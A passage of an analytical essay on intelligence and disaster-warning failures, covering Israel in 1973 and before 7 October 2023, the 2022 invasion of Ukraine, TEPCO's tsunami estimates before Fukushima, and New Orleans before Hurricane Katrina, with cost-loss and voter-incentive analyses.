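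Historians disagree about whether Sadat meant to attack in May, so the alarm was not necessarily false. If he did, the mobilisation may have deterred him. But to Israelis, it looked as though the chief of staff had spent a lot of money for nothing and the intelligence branch had been right.

Early on 6 October 1973 a well-placed Egyptian source convinced Israel's leaders that war would begin that day. They mobilised the reserves only hours before the attack. This fits Betts's thesis about disbelief, but the disbelievers were mainly intelligence chiefs. The prime minister, Golda Meir, had relied on their judgement, so it seems harsh to say she ignored her intelligence service.

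### What Israel knew before 7 October 2023

Fifty years and a day later, Hamas, the Islamist group that governed Gaza, broke through Israel's border fence and killed about 1,200 people. Israel had had a version of the plan for more than a year. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Israel knew Hamas' attack plan more than a year ago*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, describes a document of about 40 pages that Israeli officials code-named "Jericho Wall". The plan was to fire rockets to send soldiers into their bunkers, use drones to disable the cameras and automated guns along the fence, and break through at 60 points. One of the main targets was the headquarters of the army's Gaza division. Hamas followed the plan closely, but the document didn't give a date for the attack.

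Ynet's *'Jericho Wall'* reports that Israeli intelligence first found an outline of the plan in 2018 and obtained the detailed version in May 2022. The head of military intelligence and the general in charge of the southern front both saw the document that month, Israel National News reports, but officers regarded it as a "future idea". In July 2022 the head of the operations division, Yaron Finkelman, ordered preparations for a war based on the plan. Zitun reports in *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'* that the order had no effect, so this failure was in carrying out a decision.

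The sceptical officers argued that all armies write plans they never use, and that Hamas seemed to lack the men and the skill for this one. Hamas had also been negotiating for permits for Gazans to work in Israel, which they took as a sign that it wanted calm. The Gaza division called the plan a "compass", meaning that Hamas knew where it wanted to go but had not got there. Southern Command's worst case was an incursion by about 70 attackers from two places, but around 5,000 came.

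On 6 July 2023 an analyst in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, told colleagues that Hamas commandos had just rehearsed something very like Jericho Wall, including the capture of a kibbutz. A colonel in the Gaza division praised her work but called the scenario "totally imaginative" and suggested waiting patiently. She replied that Israel had been through a similar experience on its southern front 50 years earlier. Some colleagues supported her. But she neither predicted imminent war nor disputed the common view that Yahya Sinwar, the leader of Hamas, did not want one.

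In late September or early October, a non-commissioned officer in the same unit, known as V., went further in an email to senior intelligence officers, writing that the plan was no longer only on paper and that "the sword is coming". Hanauer and Connell (2024) open *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*, a study for an American defence research institute, with this email. They report that border sentries, most of them young women, also raised the alarm, and that senior officers in a rigid hierarchy were especially quick to dismiss women's warnings.

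The warning about Jericho Wall was clear by the four tests. The harm was specific, the document was genuine, generals had read it, and they could have sent more troops to the border. Officials privately conceded to the New York Times that large reinforcements could have blunted or even prevented the attack. The warning was strategic, though unusually detailed.

Tactical warning came on the last night and was much weaker. Israel's domestic security service, the Shin Bet, noticed that Hamas had activated a number of Israeli SIM cards. Its agents dismissed this because a similar number had been activated at the same time the year before, according to Michigan Public (2025). But the earlier activation may have been part of preparations for an attack that Hamas called off. Zitun writes that Hamas had originally planned to attack during the Jewish holidays in the autumn of 2022, although Ynet puts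 the postponed attacks in the spring. At about three in the morning Finkelman, by then in charge of the southern front, took part in a telephone assessment. He thought Hamas might be holding a drill or reacting to a threat it perceived from Israel. A year earlier he had warned that Hamas could use these two explanations as cover.

### What the inquiries found

The Israeli army published its main inquiries in February 2025. One claimed that nobody, even at the lowest level, had detected any sign of the event in advance. This can be true only if "the event" means an attack on that morning, because Zitun's account of the same inquiries mentions at least ten warning signs over two years. The account also quotes officials who admitted they had read the signals without understanding them.

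A panel led by a retired general, Sami Turgeman, then reviewed 25 of the army's inquiries and interviewed about 80 officials. It judged a few of the inquiries unsatisfactory and said the army had not properly investigated its handling of Jericho Wall. The panel itself was harder on the army, according to a summary of its findings by Israel National News in November 2025. It attributed the surprise to a false picture of Hamas, poor intelligence work, neglect of the plan and several failures of organisation and command, and stressed that a lack of intelligence was not the cause.

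Another retired general, Roni Numa, is investigating the plan itself. Israel National News' *This is how the intelligence failure happened* quotes him as saying that Israel "failed to realize that we did not understand Hamas". JNS's *IDF chief says Oct. 7 probes concluded, vows larger military* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, presented the army's main lessons and gave V. a certificate of appreciation. The evidence on what politicians knew is thin, because these are the army's investigations of itself and Israel was still waiting for a state commission of inquiry on the third anniversary of the attack (Helm, 2026, *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?*).

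The error of 1973 seems to have recurred on 7 October. In both cases officers had a theory about what the enemy wanted, and interpreted its preparations as an exercise or a distant ambition. Center for Israel Education (2025) notes that the army's main findings on misjudging the enemy, missing signs and being unprepared match those of the Agranat Commission, which investigated the 1973 war. Israeli officers had studied that war for decades, and the analyst reminded the colonel in the Gaza division of its lesson, but somebody who thinks a scenario is imaginary will probably find the historical comparison far-fetched too.

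The 2023 case counts against Betts's emphasis on political leaders, because most of the documented disbelief was among colonels and generals. Israel's leaders debated whether to call up the reserves in 1973, but they held no such discussion in 2023. Herzi Halevi, then chief of staff, first heard of Jericho Wall about two weeks after the war began. However, Ynet reports that the prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, learned of the early version in 2018, and Hanauer and Connell also blame civilian leaders for moving intelligence resources away from Gaza.

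### Whether reform can help

Betts argues that organisational changes cannot prevent intelligence failures, because evidence is ambiguous and each remedy brings its own problems, so he would not have expected reform to make the Israeli army safe from surprise. A professional devil's advocate, for example, is easy to ignore. After the 1973 war, Israelis proposed six reforms, including a special intelligence adviser to the prime minister and a central evaluation unit. Betts lists an American counterpart for each, but American intelligence had also failed to foresee the war.

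He also tells a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who supposedly denied every year from 1903 to 1950 that war was imminent, and boasted of having been wrong only twice. He was right about 96 per cent of the time, but wrong in the two years when a warning was needed. An institution that rewards people for being right most of the time will tend to promote forecasters like him.

Events in September 2023 support Betts. Southern Command had set up "red teams" to challenge the accepted view of Hamas, but when they reported at the end of the month, they largely agreed with it. The army had tried the standard remedy for fixed assumptions, and it did not work. Hanauer and Connell would reply that the army tried it too late. They also criticise the lack of any formal way to bring dissent into assessments, and think officials could probably have prevented or contained the war by properly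 analysing, sharing and acting on the intelligence they had.

Some of the failures look fixable. Ynet reports that several senior officers who studied the plan in its last year did not know that Israel had found the core of it in 2018. If they had known that Hamas had been developing it for five or six years, they might have asked for more troops. Fixing this requires keeping files and showing them to the right people, not unusual imagination.

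Betts claims that some intelligence failures will always happen, which can be true even if better procedures would have prevented this one. Ikani argues in *Beyond the Binary* that warnings succeed or fail by degrees. A reform that gives commanders six more hours, or puts several more companies on the border, is worthwhile even if the attack still comes as a surprise. Betts wanted governments to ensure that existing forces could go into action when needed. Zamir likewise says that the army now plans to be ready for a war that starts without warning. That seems safer, since it doesn't depend on future officers being more open-minded than their predecessors.

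### Ukraine in 2022

The invasion of Ukraine is a useful test because the warnings that France and Germany disbelieved were public. American and British officials released an unusual amount of intelligence to show that Russia was preparing to attack. But the French and German governments remembered 2003, when American and British intelligence had been wrong about Iraq's weapons. French officials also thought that Russia would lose far too much by conquering Ukraine.

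They were right about the cost but wrong to assume that Vladimir Putin saw it too, or that it would stop him if he did. The earlier cases also show that a victim's view of what an attacker ought to do is a poor guide to what he will do. Stalin was right that Germany would be foolish to fight on two fronts. Israeli analysts in 1973 were right that Egypt could not match their air force. Raad Saad, who drew up the Hamas plan, opposed using it because he thought Israel's response would devastate Gaza and bring down Hamas. Steury recounts that Hitler told the Finnish leader Carl Gustav Mannerheim in 1942 that he had had no idea how many tanks the Soviet Union possessed, but would have invaded even if he had known.

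Ukraine's reaction is harder to classify. President Volodymyr Zelensky asked Western leaders in January not to spread panic, and he did not order a general mobilisation until Russia attacked. He may have doubted the warnings, but even if he believed them he had reason to keep quiet, since open preparations for war would have damaged the economy and given Russia a pretext. Ukraine's armed forces moved many of their aircraft and air defences shortly before the invasion, an inconspicuous precaution of the kind Stalin neglected.

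The United States is the clearest exception to Betts's thesis, because its leaders believed their intelligence services' warning that Russia would invade Ukraine, and said so repeatedly. This did not prevent the war. President Joe Biden had ruled out sending American troops to fight, so the warning mainly gave his government time to send weapons and prepare sanctions. American officials also expected Kyiv to fall within days. A European government that trusted both predictions would have been right about the invasion but might have seen little point in arming Ukraine.

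## Estimates set aside because experts disagreed: Fukushima

The Israeli officers who read the plan for 7 October thought that Hamas could not carry it out. By contrast, managers at the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) asked for more research before accepting or rejecting an estimate that a tsunami could flood their Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, on Japan's Pacific coast. That research was still unfinished when the tsunami came on 11 March 2011.

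A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so it needs electricity and pumps to stay cool. Acton and Hibbs (2012), in *Why Fukushima Was Preventable*, describe how the plant lost both. A magnitude 9.0 earthquake destroyed all six power lines from the grid, and the emergency diesel generators started. About 45 minutes later the tsunami wrecked the seawater pumps, and eleven of the twelve generators in service failed. Three reactors lost cooling over the next three days, and their fuel melted. More than 300,000 people left the area around the plant.

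TEPCO had prepared for a tsunami of 5.7 metres. The one that came was about 13 metres high at the shore.

### What TEPCO knew by the end of 2008

TEPCO first designed the plant for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, the height that waves from a Chilean earthquake had reached on that coast in 1960. In 2002 it voluntarily raised the figure to 5.7 metres, using a new method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers. The new figure was higher than the ground under the seawater pumps, but the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), did not review the calculation.

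Also in 2002, the government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion published a long-term assessment of earthquakes off eastern Japan. In spring 2008 TEPCO used it to calculate the effects of a magnitude 8.3 earthquake off that coast. The heights below, in metres, come from Asahi Shimbun's *TEPCO warned of big tsunami 4 days prior to March 11*.

| | Height |
|---|---|
| Ground under the seawater pumps | 4 |
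| Tsunami that TEPCO planned for | 5.7 |
| Ground under the reactor buildings | 10 |
| 2008 calculation: seaward side of reactors 1 to 4 | 8.4 to 9.3 |
| 2008 calculation: highest point reached on land | 15.7 |
| 2011 tsunami: near the shore | 13 |
| 2011 tsunami: around the reactor buildings | 11.5 to 15.5 |

The figure of 15.7 metres makes the calculation look more accurate than it was. It is the highest point TEPCO's engineers expected the water to reach after running up the slope. In front of the three reactors that later melted down, they expected a much smaller wave than the one that came. They had assumed an earthquake of magnitude 8.3, and the actual earthquake, at magnitude 9.0, released about eleven times as much energy. But they had shown that seawater could reach the main buildings, and TEPCO did not need a precise height to see that this was dangerous.

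Sakae Muto, then deputy head of TEPCO's nuclear division, learned of the result in June 2008, according to Asahi Shimbun's *TEPCO knew of tsunami danger in 2008*. In October the company asked the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to review its methods of modelling tsunamis. Ichiro Takekuro, an executive vice president, heard about the calculation only after this request. In December TEPCO ran a second calculation using a different method, but it published neither calculation.

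Some TEPCO staff thought the company would have to act. At a meeting on 10 September 2008, which the plant's director attended, they handed out a paper calling it "indispensable" to develop measures against a higher tsunami. They wrote that the government's findings were "difficult to completely deny". Chiba reports in *Document shows TEPCO recognized risk of huge tsunami at Fukushima plant in 2008* that TEPCO disclosed the paper only in 2015, during a lawsuit, and argued that it mentioned possible future measures but no specific risk. The paper's wording is general, but TEPCO's engineers had calculated a specific risk in the spring of 2008.

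### The Jogan tsunami and the last meeting

Geologists had meanwhile found evidence that did not depend on a model. In 869 the Jogan earthquake sent a tsunami over the coast north of the plant. In a 2001 paper, scientists estimated that the waves had been nearly eight metres high at Soma, 40 kilometres from Fukushima Daiichi, and had carried sand four kilometres inland across the Sendai plain. They also found two older layers of sand and estimated that such tsunamis came every 800 to 1,100 years. Because more than 1,100 years had passed since the Jogan tsunami, they thought another was likely.

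TEPCO left the Jogan tsunami out of its planning. The Associated Press found a 2007 article in which two of the company's employees and three outside researchers argued that records from before 1896 could be less reliable, because people might have misread or misrecorded the water's height. They recommended excluding records that appeared unreliable. That is sensible for written records, but the evidence for Jogan also included a layer of sand four kilometres from the sea, which a recording error could not explain.

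In June 2009 Yukinobu Okamura, a tsunami expert at a government research institute, told an official nuclear safety panel that he found it "unacceptable" to ignore Jogan. A TEPCO representative replied that there was no record of significant damage from it, especially near Fukushima, according to DW's *Atomic warnings ignored* (2011). That year other researchers concluded that the Jogan tsunami had reached 1.5 kilometres inland at Namie, about ten kilometres from the plant.

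NISA was also slow to act. In September 2009 TEPCO told a NISA official that a tsunami of more than six metres could hit the plant, but the official did not ask for protective measures. In February 2011 NISA allowed the oldest reactor to run for another ten years, after a review that concentrated on ageing equipment and did not reconsider the tsunami risk.

TEPCO finally gave NISA its calculations in writing at a meeting on 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster. Masaru Kobayashi, who headed the agency's earthquake-safety section, had called it after hearing about the research on Jogan. He described the meeting as polite and said it lasted 30 or 40 minutes (Kageyama, 2012, *Japan planned review of tsunami risk, but too late*). TEPCO promised a new assessment of the plant by October. Kobayashi said he had asked for a quick response, but TEPCO denied that NISA had told it to prepare for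 a larger tsunami. Both accounts date from after the accident, when each side had reason to blame the other. Nobody could have protected the plant in four days, so the decisions that mattered were made in 2008 and 2009.

### Asking for more study

Defending the company, a TEPCO spokesman told Nuclear Engineering International that its engineers had assumed severe conditions "without reasonable wave source models". To simulate a tsunami, engineers have to specify which part of the seabed moves and how. Nobody had a record of a suitable earthquake off Fukushima, so TEPCO's engineers used one from the Sanriku coast farther north, where an earthquake had caused a great tsunami in 1896. The company regarded the result as hypothetical. It also said that experts disagreed about how to estimate such an earthquake, and that a leading researcher wanted more surveys before anyone applied the Jogan evidence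 to the plant.

Experts did disagree. In January 2011, the government body that had produced the 2002 assessment was still predicting an earthquake of about magnitude 7.5 off Miyagi, the region just north of Fukushima. The magnitude of the March earthquake surprised seismologists. Acton and Hibbs, who think the accident was preventable, admit that warning signs are easier to spot afterwards and that engineers would have had trouble picking out the studies that mattered.

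But the lack of a recorded earthquake off Fukushima was weak evidence of safety. If such earthquakes come about once in a thousand years, a few centuries of good records will probably contain none. Yuichi Namegaya's institute had estimated that a full reassessment needed two or three more years. He told Kageyama that the danger clearly existed and that the time was needed to establish its extent.

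More study is worth waiting for when the answer could change the decision and waiting does little harm. TEPCO had a good case for studying the height of a sea wall, because a ten-metre wall does little against a 13-metre wave. It had a much weaker case for waiting to waterproof the rooms that held its generators and batteries, because waterproofing helps against a flood of almost any size. The company could have consulted the civil engineers and started on the watertight doors in the same week. It only consulted the engineers, and Acton and Hibbs found that even the promised follow-up with the society had apparently not taken place. Whatever Muto intended, the request for study delayed action.

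### What protection would have cost

Disagreement among experts may lower the probability that goes into the cost-loss rule, but it doesn't bring it to zero.

If a great tsunami comes once in 1,000 years on average, the chance of at least one in 30 years is 1 − 0.999³⁰, or about 3 per cent. In 2006 TEPCO told an international conference that there was about a 10 per cent chance within 50 years of a tsunami higher than the plant was designed for, and a 1 per cent chance of one above ten metres. One measure of the loss comes from a Tokyo court, which in 2022 ordered four former TEPCO executives to pay 13.32 trillion yen ($97 billion) for the damage (Fortune, 2022).

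| Assumption | Chance of flooding | Chance × $97 billion |
|---|---|---|
| One great tsunami per 1,000 years, over 30 years | 3% | $2.9 billion |
| TEPCO's figure for more than ten metres, over 50 years | 1% | $970 million |
| As in the first row, but with only one chance in ten that the geologists are right | 0.3% | $290 million |

Flood protection work in France gives a rough idea of the cost. After a storm flooded part of the Blayais nuclear plant in 1999, regulators made all 19 French nuclear stations review their defences and waterproof the rooms containing emergency equipment. Some also had to raise their dikes. The work cost the operator €110 million over seven years, or about €6 million per station. Protecting Fukushima Daiichi would probably have cost more, because its pumps and generators were more exposed. But TEPCO could have spent about 40 times the French average and still roughly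 broken even in the least favourable row of the table.

The calculation favours the critics in two ways. First, it uses the accident's $97 billion cost, which nobody knew in 2008, although Chernobyl had already shown that an accident could empty a whole region. If TEPCO had expected a tenth of that loss, the first row would come to $290 million, which still favours acting. Second, the calculation assumes that the precautions would have worked.

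The Tokai-2 plant, about 160 kilometres south of Fukushima, offers some evidence that protective measures would have saved Fukushima. Its owner had built a wall to protect the seawater pumps and was still sealing the gaps where pipes entered the two pump pits. When the tsunami came, water got into the unfinished pit and disabled a pump that cooled one emergency generator. The finished pit stayed dry, which saved the pumps for two other generators. Acton and Hibbs think the plant would almost certainly have lost all three generators without this work. Tokai-2 shows that even half-finished measures can keep a plant's power on, but the tsunami there was less severe, so it does not prove that the same measures would have been enough at Fukushima.

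The Onagawa plant, about 120 kilometres north of Fukushima, was better protected from the start. Decades before TEPCO's calculation, the Tohoku Electric Power Company moved the planned site to higher ground farther from the sea, because one of its civil engineers knew the local history of tsunamis and insisted. The 2011 tsunami devastated the town of Onagawa, but the plant escaped serious damage. Tohoku Electric had an easier choice than TEPCO, however, because moving a planned plant costs far less than rebuilding an operating one. Tokai-2 is therefore the fairer comparison with what TEPCO could have done after 2008.

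### A regulator close to the industry

A regulator could have settled the matter by ordering the work. Japan's parliament appointed its own commission to investigate the accident. In July 2012 the commission called the disaster man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO.

Acton and Hibbs describe close ties between the regulator, NISA, and the nuclear industry. NISA was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Senior regulators moved into top jobs at the power companies, while industry experts went to work for the body that gave NISA technical advice. No tsunami specialists helped to draft the tsunami clauses in the 2006 safety guidelines, which only required plants to withstand a tsunami that "could be appropriately postulated".

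Some officials told Acton and Hibbs that NISA had no power to impose tsunami defences, but some industry executives said it did. After the accident NISA quickly ordered coastal plants to build sea walls at least 15 metres high, so it could evidently make demands when politicians wanted it to. Acton and Hibbs suspect that legal powers mattered little before the accident, because neither NISA nor TEPCO saw an extreme tsunami as a serious threat. This fits the parliamentary commission's finding quite well, since a regulator that depends on the industry for expertise will probably share its beliefs about what is dangerous.

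### The courts on foreseeability

Japanese judges disagreed about whether TEPCO's executives should have foreseen the disaster. In the criminal case, Muto, Takekuro and the former chairman, Tsunehisa Katsumata, faced charges of negligence over the deaths of 44 people, most of them sick or elderly residents who had to evacuate. The Tokyo District Court acquitted all three in 2019, finding that they could not have foreseen the tsunami, as World Nuclear News' *Court clears three former Tepco executives* reports. An appeal court agreed. On 5 March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of Muto and Takekuro, according to The Japan Times (2025). Katsumata had died the year before.

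In the civil case brought by TEPCO's shareholders, judges ordered executives to pay 13.32 trillion yen in 2022, finding that they could have prevented the disaster by taking due care. The Tokyo High Court overturned that order on 6 June 2025. It held that the tsunami was not foreseeable, as JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025) reports, and that the data had given the executives no sense of urgency. The shareholders said they would appeal to the Supreme Court. IMPO's *Japanese Court Rejects Damage Claims Against Utility Executives Over Fukushima Disaster* reports that one of their lawyers, Hiroyuki Kawai, objected that nobody could ever be liable on this reasoning, since earthquakes and tsunamis are still impossible to predict.

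Kawai has a point, at least about how to run a nuclear plant. Judges have reason to demand strong evidence before they convict a manager or order him to pay billions, and a 3 per cent chance over 30 years may well fall short of that. But the same chance is more than enough to justify installing a few watertight doors, so the acquittals do not show that TEPCO was right to wait.

Evacuees have won some cases against TEPCO but ultimately none against the state, which the Supreme Court cleared of liability in June 2022. In January 2026 the same court dismissed appeals in nine evacuee lawsuits, leaving in place rulings that ordered TEPCO but not the government to pay, according to *The State of Fukushima's Recovery 15 Years after 3/11*. On 2 September 2026 a court in Osaka ordered TEPCO to pay about 90 million yen to some of the 221 evacuees in another case. It cleared the government because regulating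 TEPCO would hardly have averted the accident, as 张 (2026) reported for China's Xinhua news agency in *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者*. This is a stronger defence than saying the accident was unforeseeable, because a precaution that would have failed is not worth taking. It is most persuasive for a sea wall built to the 2008 estimate, which the larger wave might have overtopped, and less persuasive for generators on higher ground, which the shareholders had argued would have prevented the disaster.

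## Known hazards and weak incentives to prepare: New Orleans before Katrina

TEPCO could say that experts disagreed about tsunamis off Fukushima, but officials in New Orleans had no comparable excuse before Hurricane Katrina. The hurricane struck on 29 August 2005 and flooded most of the city. The US National Hurricane Center now attributes 1,392 deaths to it. Much of New Orleans lies below sea level, inside a ring of levees (earth banks) and floodwalls, so water that gets past them is trapped. *A Failure of Initiative* (2006), the report of a House of Representatives committee, calls it "a well-known and repeatedly documented fact" that a severe hurricane could overwhelm these defences.

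### What officials knew about the levees

In 1965 Hurricane Betsy broke through the existing levees and left 81 people dead. The US Army Corps of Engineers designed a new system to withstand a "standard project hurricane", a hypothetical storm of a severity expected about once every 200 to 300 years. On today's five-category scale, it had the winds of a category 2 hurricane, the storm surge of a category 3 and the low pressure of a category 4. Some economists preferred a lower standard because cheaper levees would have given more benefit per dollar. The Corps' district commander told a hearing in 1978 that the threat to human life ruled out a lower standard.

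So the Corps had chosen the limit deliberately and knew that worse storms were possible. Its August 2000 plan for draining the city assumed that a category 4 or 5 hurricane might send water over the levees and perhaps breach them completely. The Corps discussed a study of stronger levees but never formally began one. It had not finished the existing project either, and the completion date had slipped from 1978 to 1991 and then to 2008 (Healy and Malhotra, *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, 2009).

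Nobody was in charge of the whole system. The Corps handed finished sections to local levee districts, while separate water and sewer boards ran the pumps. Raymond Seed, an engineer who investigated the failures, said the Corps had wanted to put floodgates on three canals, which might have prevented the three main breaches downtown. The local bodies rejected the idea because, Seed said, "these guys don't get along". Inspectors rated the levees "acceptable" every year from 2001 to 2004, although investigators later found trees growing along two of the canals, against the Corps' standards. Months before Katrina, residents beside the 17th Street Canal said water was seeping into their yards.

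In September 2004 Hurricane Ivan threatened New Orleans and then missed it. Two months later Shirley Laska, of the University of New Orleans, published an account of how a direct hit would have sent water over the levees and flooded parts of the city 20 feet deep. She also cited surveys in which two-thirds of the people who could have left but stayed said they had felt safe at home. Meyer (2006), in *Why We Under-Prepare for Hazards*, calls Ivan a "full dress rehearsal" because the evacuation exposed many of the weaknesses that Katrina exposed again a year later.

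*Hurricane Katrina*, an opinion piece from Louisiana State University's law school, blames politicians for not mentioning floods when they told people to leave. It argues that they had got away with 40 years of false alarms, and that admitting the danger would have hurt the property market. The motive is plausible, but the claim that they didn't mention floods is too strong, because the governor and the mayor did warn of flooding plainly, though very late. On the weekend before landfall, Governor Kathleen Blanco said on CNN that the surge could bring 15 to 20 feet of water, and Mayor Ray Nagin said it would most likely topple the levee system.

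### The Hurricane Pam exercise

Officials had also rehearsed the disaster. *Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of a Senate committee's report on Katrina, traces the exercise back to 1998, when Hurricane Georges turned away from the city at the last moment and state planners realised how unprepared they were. In August 2000 they asked the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) for money to write a plan, but FEMA did not respond. Work began in late 2001 but kept stopping, partly because FEMA moved staff to homeland security. When more money arrived in 2004, the planners had so little time to spend it that they held the exercise first and wrote the plan from the results.

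The exercise ran from 16 to 23 July 2004 and involved more than 300 people from 15 federal agencies, 20 state agencies, 13 parishes (Louisiana's counties) and five volunteer organisations. They assumed that a slow-moving category 3 hurricane had flooded the whole city, and worked on search and rescue, shelter, medical care, schools, temporary housing and debris. FEMA had thought the original proposal too expensive, so state officials had cut six topics, including evacuation before the storm. Witnesses told the Senate committee that other plans already covered evacuation.

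The planners expected 200,000 to 300,000 people to need evacuating after landfall. The Senate committee says they estimated 67,000 deaths, while the Associated Press, which obtained the 412-page report, puts their estimate at 61,290. A 2001 planning document had suggested 5,000 deaths, though only within the city, so nobody should have put much trust in the exact number.

By August 2004 the planners had a 120-page draft plan, but it did not settle how to move rescued people out of the area or how to evacuate hospitals and nursing homes. They had to postpone a session planned for September because FEMA could not find $15,000 for travel expenses, about 1 per cent of what it eventually committed to the project. The Senate committee thought Louisiana should have considered paying. Eric Tolbert, then FEMA's director of response, said the turning point came after the Indian Ocean tsunami of December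 2004, when he told the agency's head, Michael Brown, that a hurricane in New Orleans might kill more people.

The transport workshop finally took place in late July 2005. Participants wanted 600 buses and 1,200 drivers in place 50 hours before landfall, and reported that planning for buses and people was "less than 10% done". New Orleans had reserved buses but no qualified drivers. The medical workshop ended on 24 August, five days before Katrina. The contractor sent FEMA a hasty draft of the transport plan on 27 August.

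| | Pam | Katrina |
|---|---|---|
| Storm | Slow category 3, direct hit | Stronger and faster, with its eye to the east |
| How the city flooded | Water came over the levees | Water came over some levees and through walls that failed |
| Deaths | 61,290 or 67,000 | 1,392 |
| Hospitals | Overcrowded, with generators failing | Floodwater trapped patients, and there was no finished plan to move them |
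| Rescued people | Buses would take them from dry ground to shelters | Many waited on dry ground for days without food or water |

Meyer wrote that the imaginary storm breached the levees, but according to the Associated Press, the planners did not predict any breaks. During Katrina, the worst flooding came from broken walls, and the Corps' own investigation later found that several had given way before the water reached their tops. The planners' mistake made little difference to the rescue, since people would need buses whether the water came over the walls or through them. It mattered more for prevention, because someone worried only about water coming over the top would have asked for higher walls, when the city also needed stronger ones.

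Pam's estimate of deaths was also far too high, perhaps because most residents left before Katrina arrived. But it does not seem to have made officials complacent or sceptical. In a briefing on 27 August, FEMA predicted that Katrina would be worse than the exercise. By early the next morning, a day before landfall, staff at the federal coordination centre had searched the plan and found tasks for federal agencies that nobody had started.

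Pam met the four tests of a clear warning. The participants specified the harm, they were credible, the agencies responsible for acting took part, and those agencies had 13 months to find buses. The failures were mostly in the last two steps of the chain, decision and execution. Madhu Beriwal, whose company ran the exercise, said that even the unfinished plan helped save lives. She had an interest in saying so, but the Senate committee agreed that Pam improved the response. However, a finished plan would not have prevented the flooding, because Pam's planners had explicitly set out to plan the response, not to reduce the damage.

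### Why voters give little credit for preparation

An elected official has less reason than a city to prepare for a rare disaster. If the standard project hurricane comes once in 200 to 300 years, the chance of at least one in a four-year term is 1.3 to 2 per cent, compared with 12 to 18 per cent over the 40 years between Betsy and Katrina. Under the cost-loss rule, stronger levees can therefore be worthwhile for the city even though an official who cares only about the next election would rather spend the money on something else.

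Healy and Malhotra tested whether voters correct this by rewarding preparation. They compared county results in the five American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal spending and disaster damage in the three years before each. Relief meant money spent after a disaster, such as payments to farmers for lost crops. Preparedness meant money spent beforehand, such as grants for flood control. Their basic model was

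vote = county effect + year effect + β₁ × damage + β₂ × relief + β₃ × preparedness + β₄ × previous vote + error,

where "vote" is the percentage for the president's party. Damage and both kinds of spending enter as ln(dollars per person + 1). The county effect removes lasting differences between counties, and the year effect removes national swings. The estimates therefore depend on whether the president's party did unusually well in a county when spending there was unusually high.

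Relief spending won votes. In the version of the model that also includes earlier preparedness spending, β₂ is 0.454, so raising relief from $1 to $10 per person gained the party 0.454 × (ln 11 − ln 2), or about 0.77 percentage points. The coefficient on preparedness spending, β₃, is −0.136, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Voters rewarded only relief that went directly to individuals, and clearing debris for a whole community won no detectable votes.

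The federal government spent accordingly, averaging $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness from 1985 to 2004. Healy and Malhotra found that 1 per cent more preparedness spending over two election cycles was associated with 0.105 per cent less damage in the next. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so this saved about $49.4 million. The extra spending cost $6.7 million, a return of $7.37 per dollar. The return rises to about $15 if later cycles are included, assuming 4 per cent annual interest and 6 per cent annual depreciation of the investments.

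That figure is uncertain. The standard error on the 0.105 implies a 95 per cent range of roughly $1.60 to $13 for the single-cycle return. The estimate is also an average over past projects, and Healy and Malhotra warn that the next project may do less good if governments have already built the most urgent ones. Still, even the bottom of the range is above $1, so more preparedness was probably worth buying.

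The finding about votes has limits too. Healy and Malhotra found that governments give more relief to counties that already support them, and controlling for the previous vote may not fully correct for this. The study also covers presidents, while levee boards and state officials made many of the decisions in New Orleans. Katrina was an exception, since the federal government sent more than $94.8 billion to the Gulf Coast and the president's party still lost heavily in 2006 and 2008. Gasper and Reeves (2011) studied elections for president and governor from 1970 to 2006 and found that voters punish leaders for severe weather damage but respond far more to what officials do about it. Voters therefore seem more attentive, but attention to the response after a storm does little to encourage anyone to build levees before it.

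Voters ignored even preparedness projects that one administration started and finished, and spending in the year before an election had about the same effect as spending over three years, so "myopic" in the study's title does not mean that voters only remember the last few months. They may ignore these projects because they cannot see what would have happened without them. A vivid disaster can increase support for preparation. In 2006, after Katrina, 64 per cent of Californian voters approved $4.1 billion for flood protection, including many who lived far from the levees. In New Orleans, the concern faded. In late 2006, 30 per cent of residents put flood defences among their top two priorities for rebuilding, but by mid-2008 only 2 per cent called them their top concern. The two questions differed, so the real fall was probably smaller.

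### Why individuals under-prepare

The voters' neglect of preparation would be less surprising if people also neglected it when their own homes were at stake. Meyer and Kunreuther (2017), in *The Ostrich Paradox*, argue that they do, and list six biases:

- myopia, or looking too short a time ahead
- amnesia about past disasters
- optimism about one's own chances
- inertia, or sticking with the present arrangement
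- simplification, or considering only a few of the relevant facts
- herding, or copying other people

One of their remedies is to describe risks over longer periods. They suggest telling people that a storm with a 1-in-100 chance each year has a better than 1-in-4 chance of coming within 25 years. (The correct figure is 22 per cent, since 1 − 0.99²⁵ = 0.22, but the advice is still sensible.)

Six biases can explain almost any failure after the event, so the list needs independent evidence. Flood insurance sales provide some, since new policies rose by 53 per cent in the year after Katrina and had fallen back to their earlier level by 2008. But Meyer (2012) points out in *Failing to Learn from Experience about Catastrophes* that people may have bought too much insurance in a panic and then sensibly cancelled it. He ran experiments because case studies can't rule out such explanations.

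He starts from a model of learning by trial and error. Let P be the chance that a homeowner puts up storm shutters this year. Next year's chance is

αP + (1 − α)x,

where α measures habit and x is how strongly this year's experience favoured shutters. A storm sets x at 1. In a quiet year x depends on how vividly the owner imagines the storm that did not come. Suppose that α is 0.6, x is 0.2 in quiet years, and P starts at 40 per cent. A storm raises P to 64 per cent, and then two quiet years lower it to 46 and 36 per cent. If storms come one year in five, P averages only 36 per cent in the long run, even when buying shutters every year would be best.

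In the main experiment, 203 students and university staff protected an imaginary house worth $50,000 through three hurricane seasons. Full protection against one storm cost $2,500, and participants could see each storm approaching. When full protection was the best choice, they bought it 33 per cent of the time in the first season and 50 per cent in the third. They bought more protection after suffering a loss. After each storm the screen also showed the damage they would have suffered without protection, but this had no detectable effect on what they bought next.

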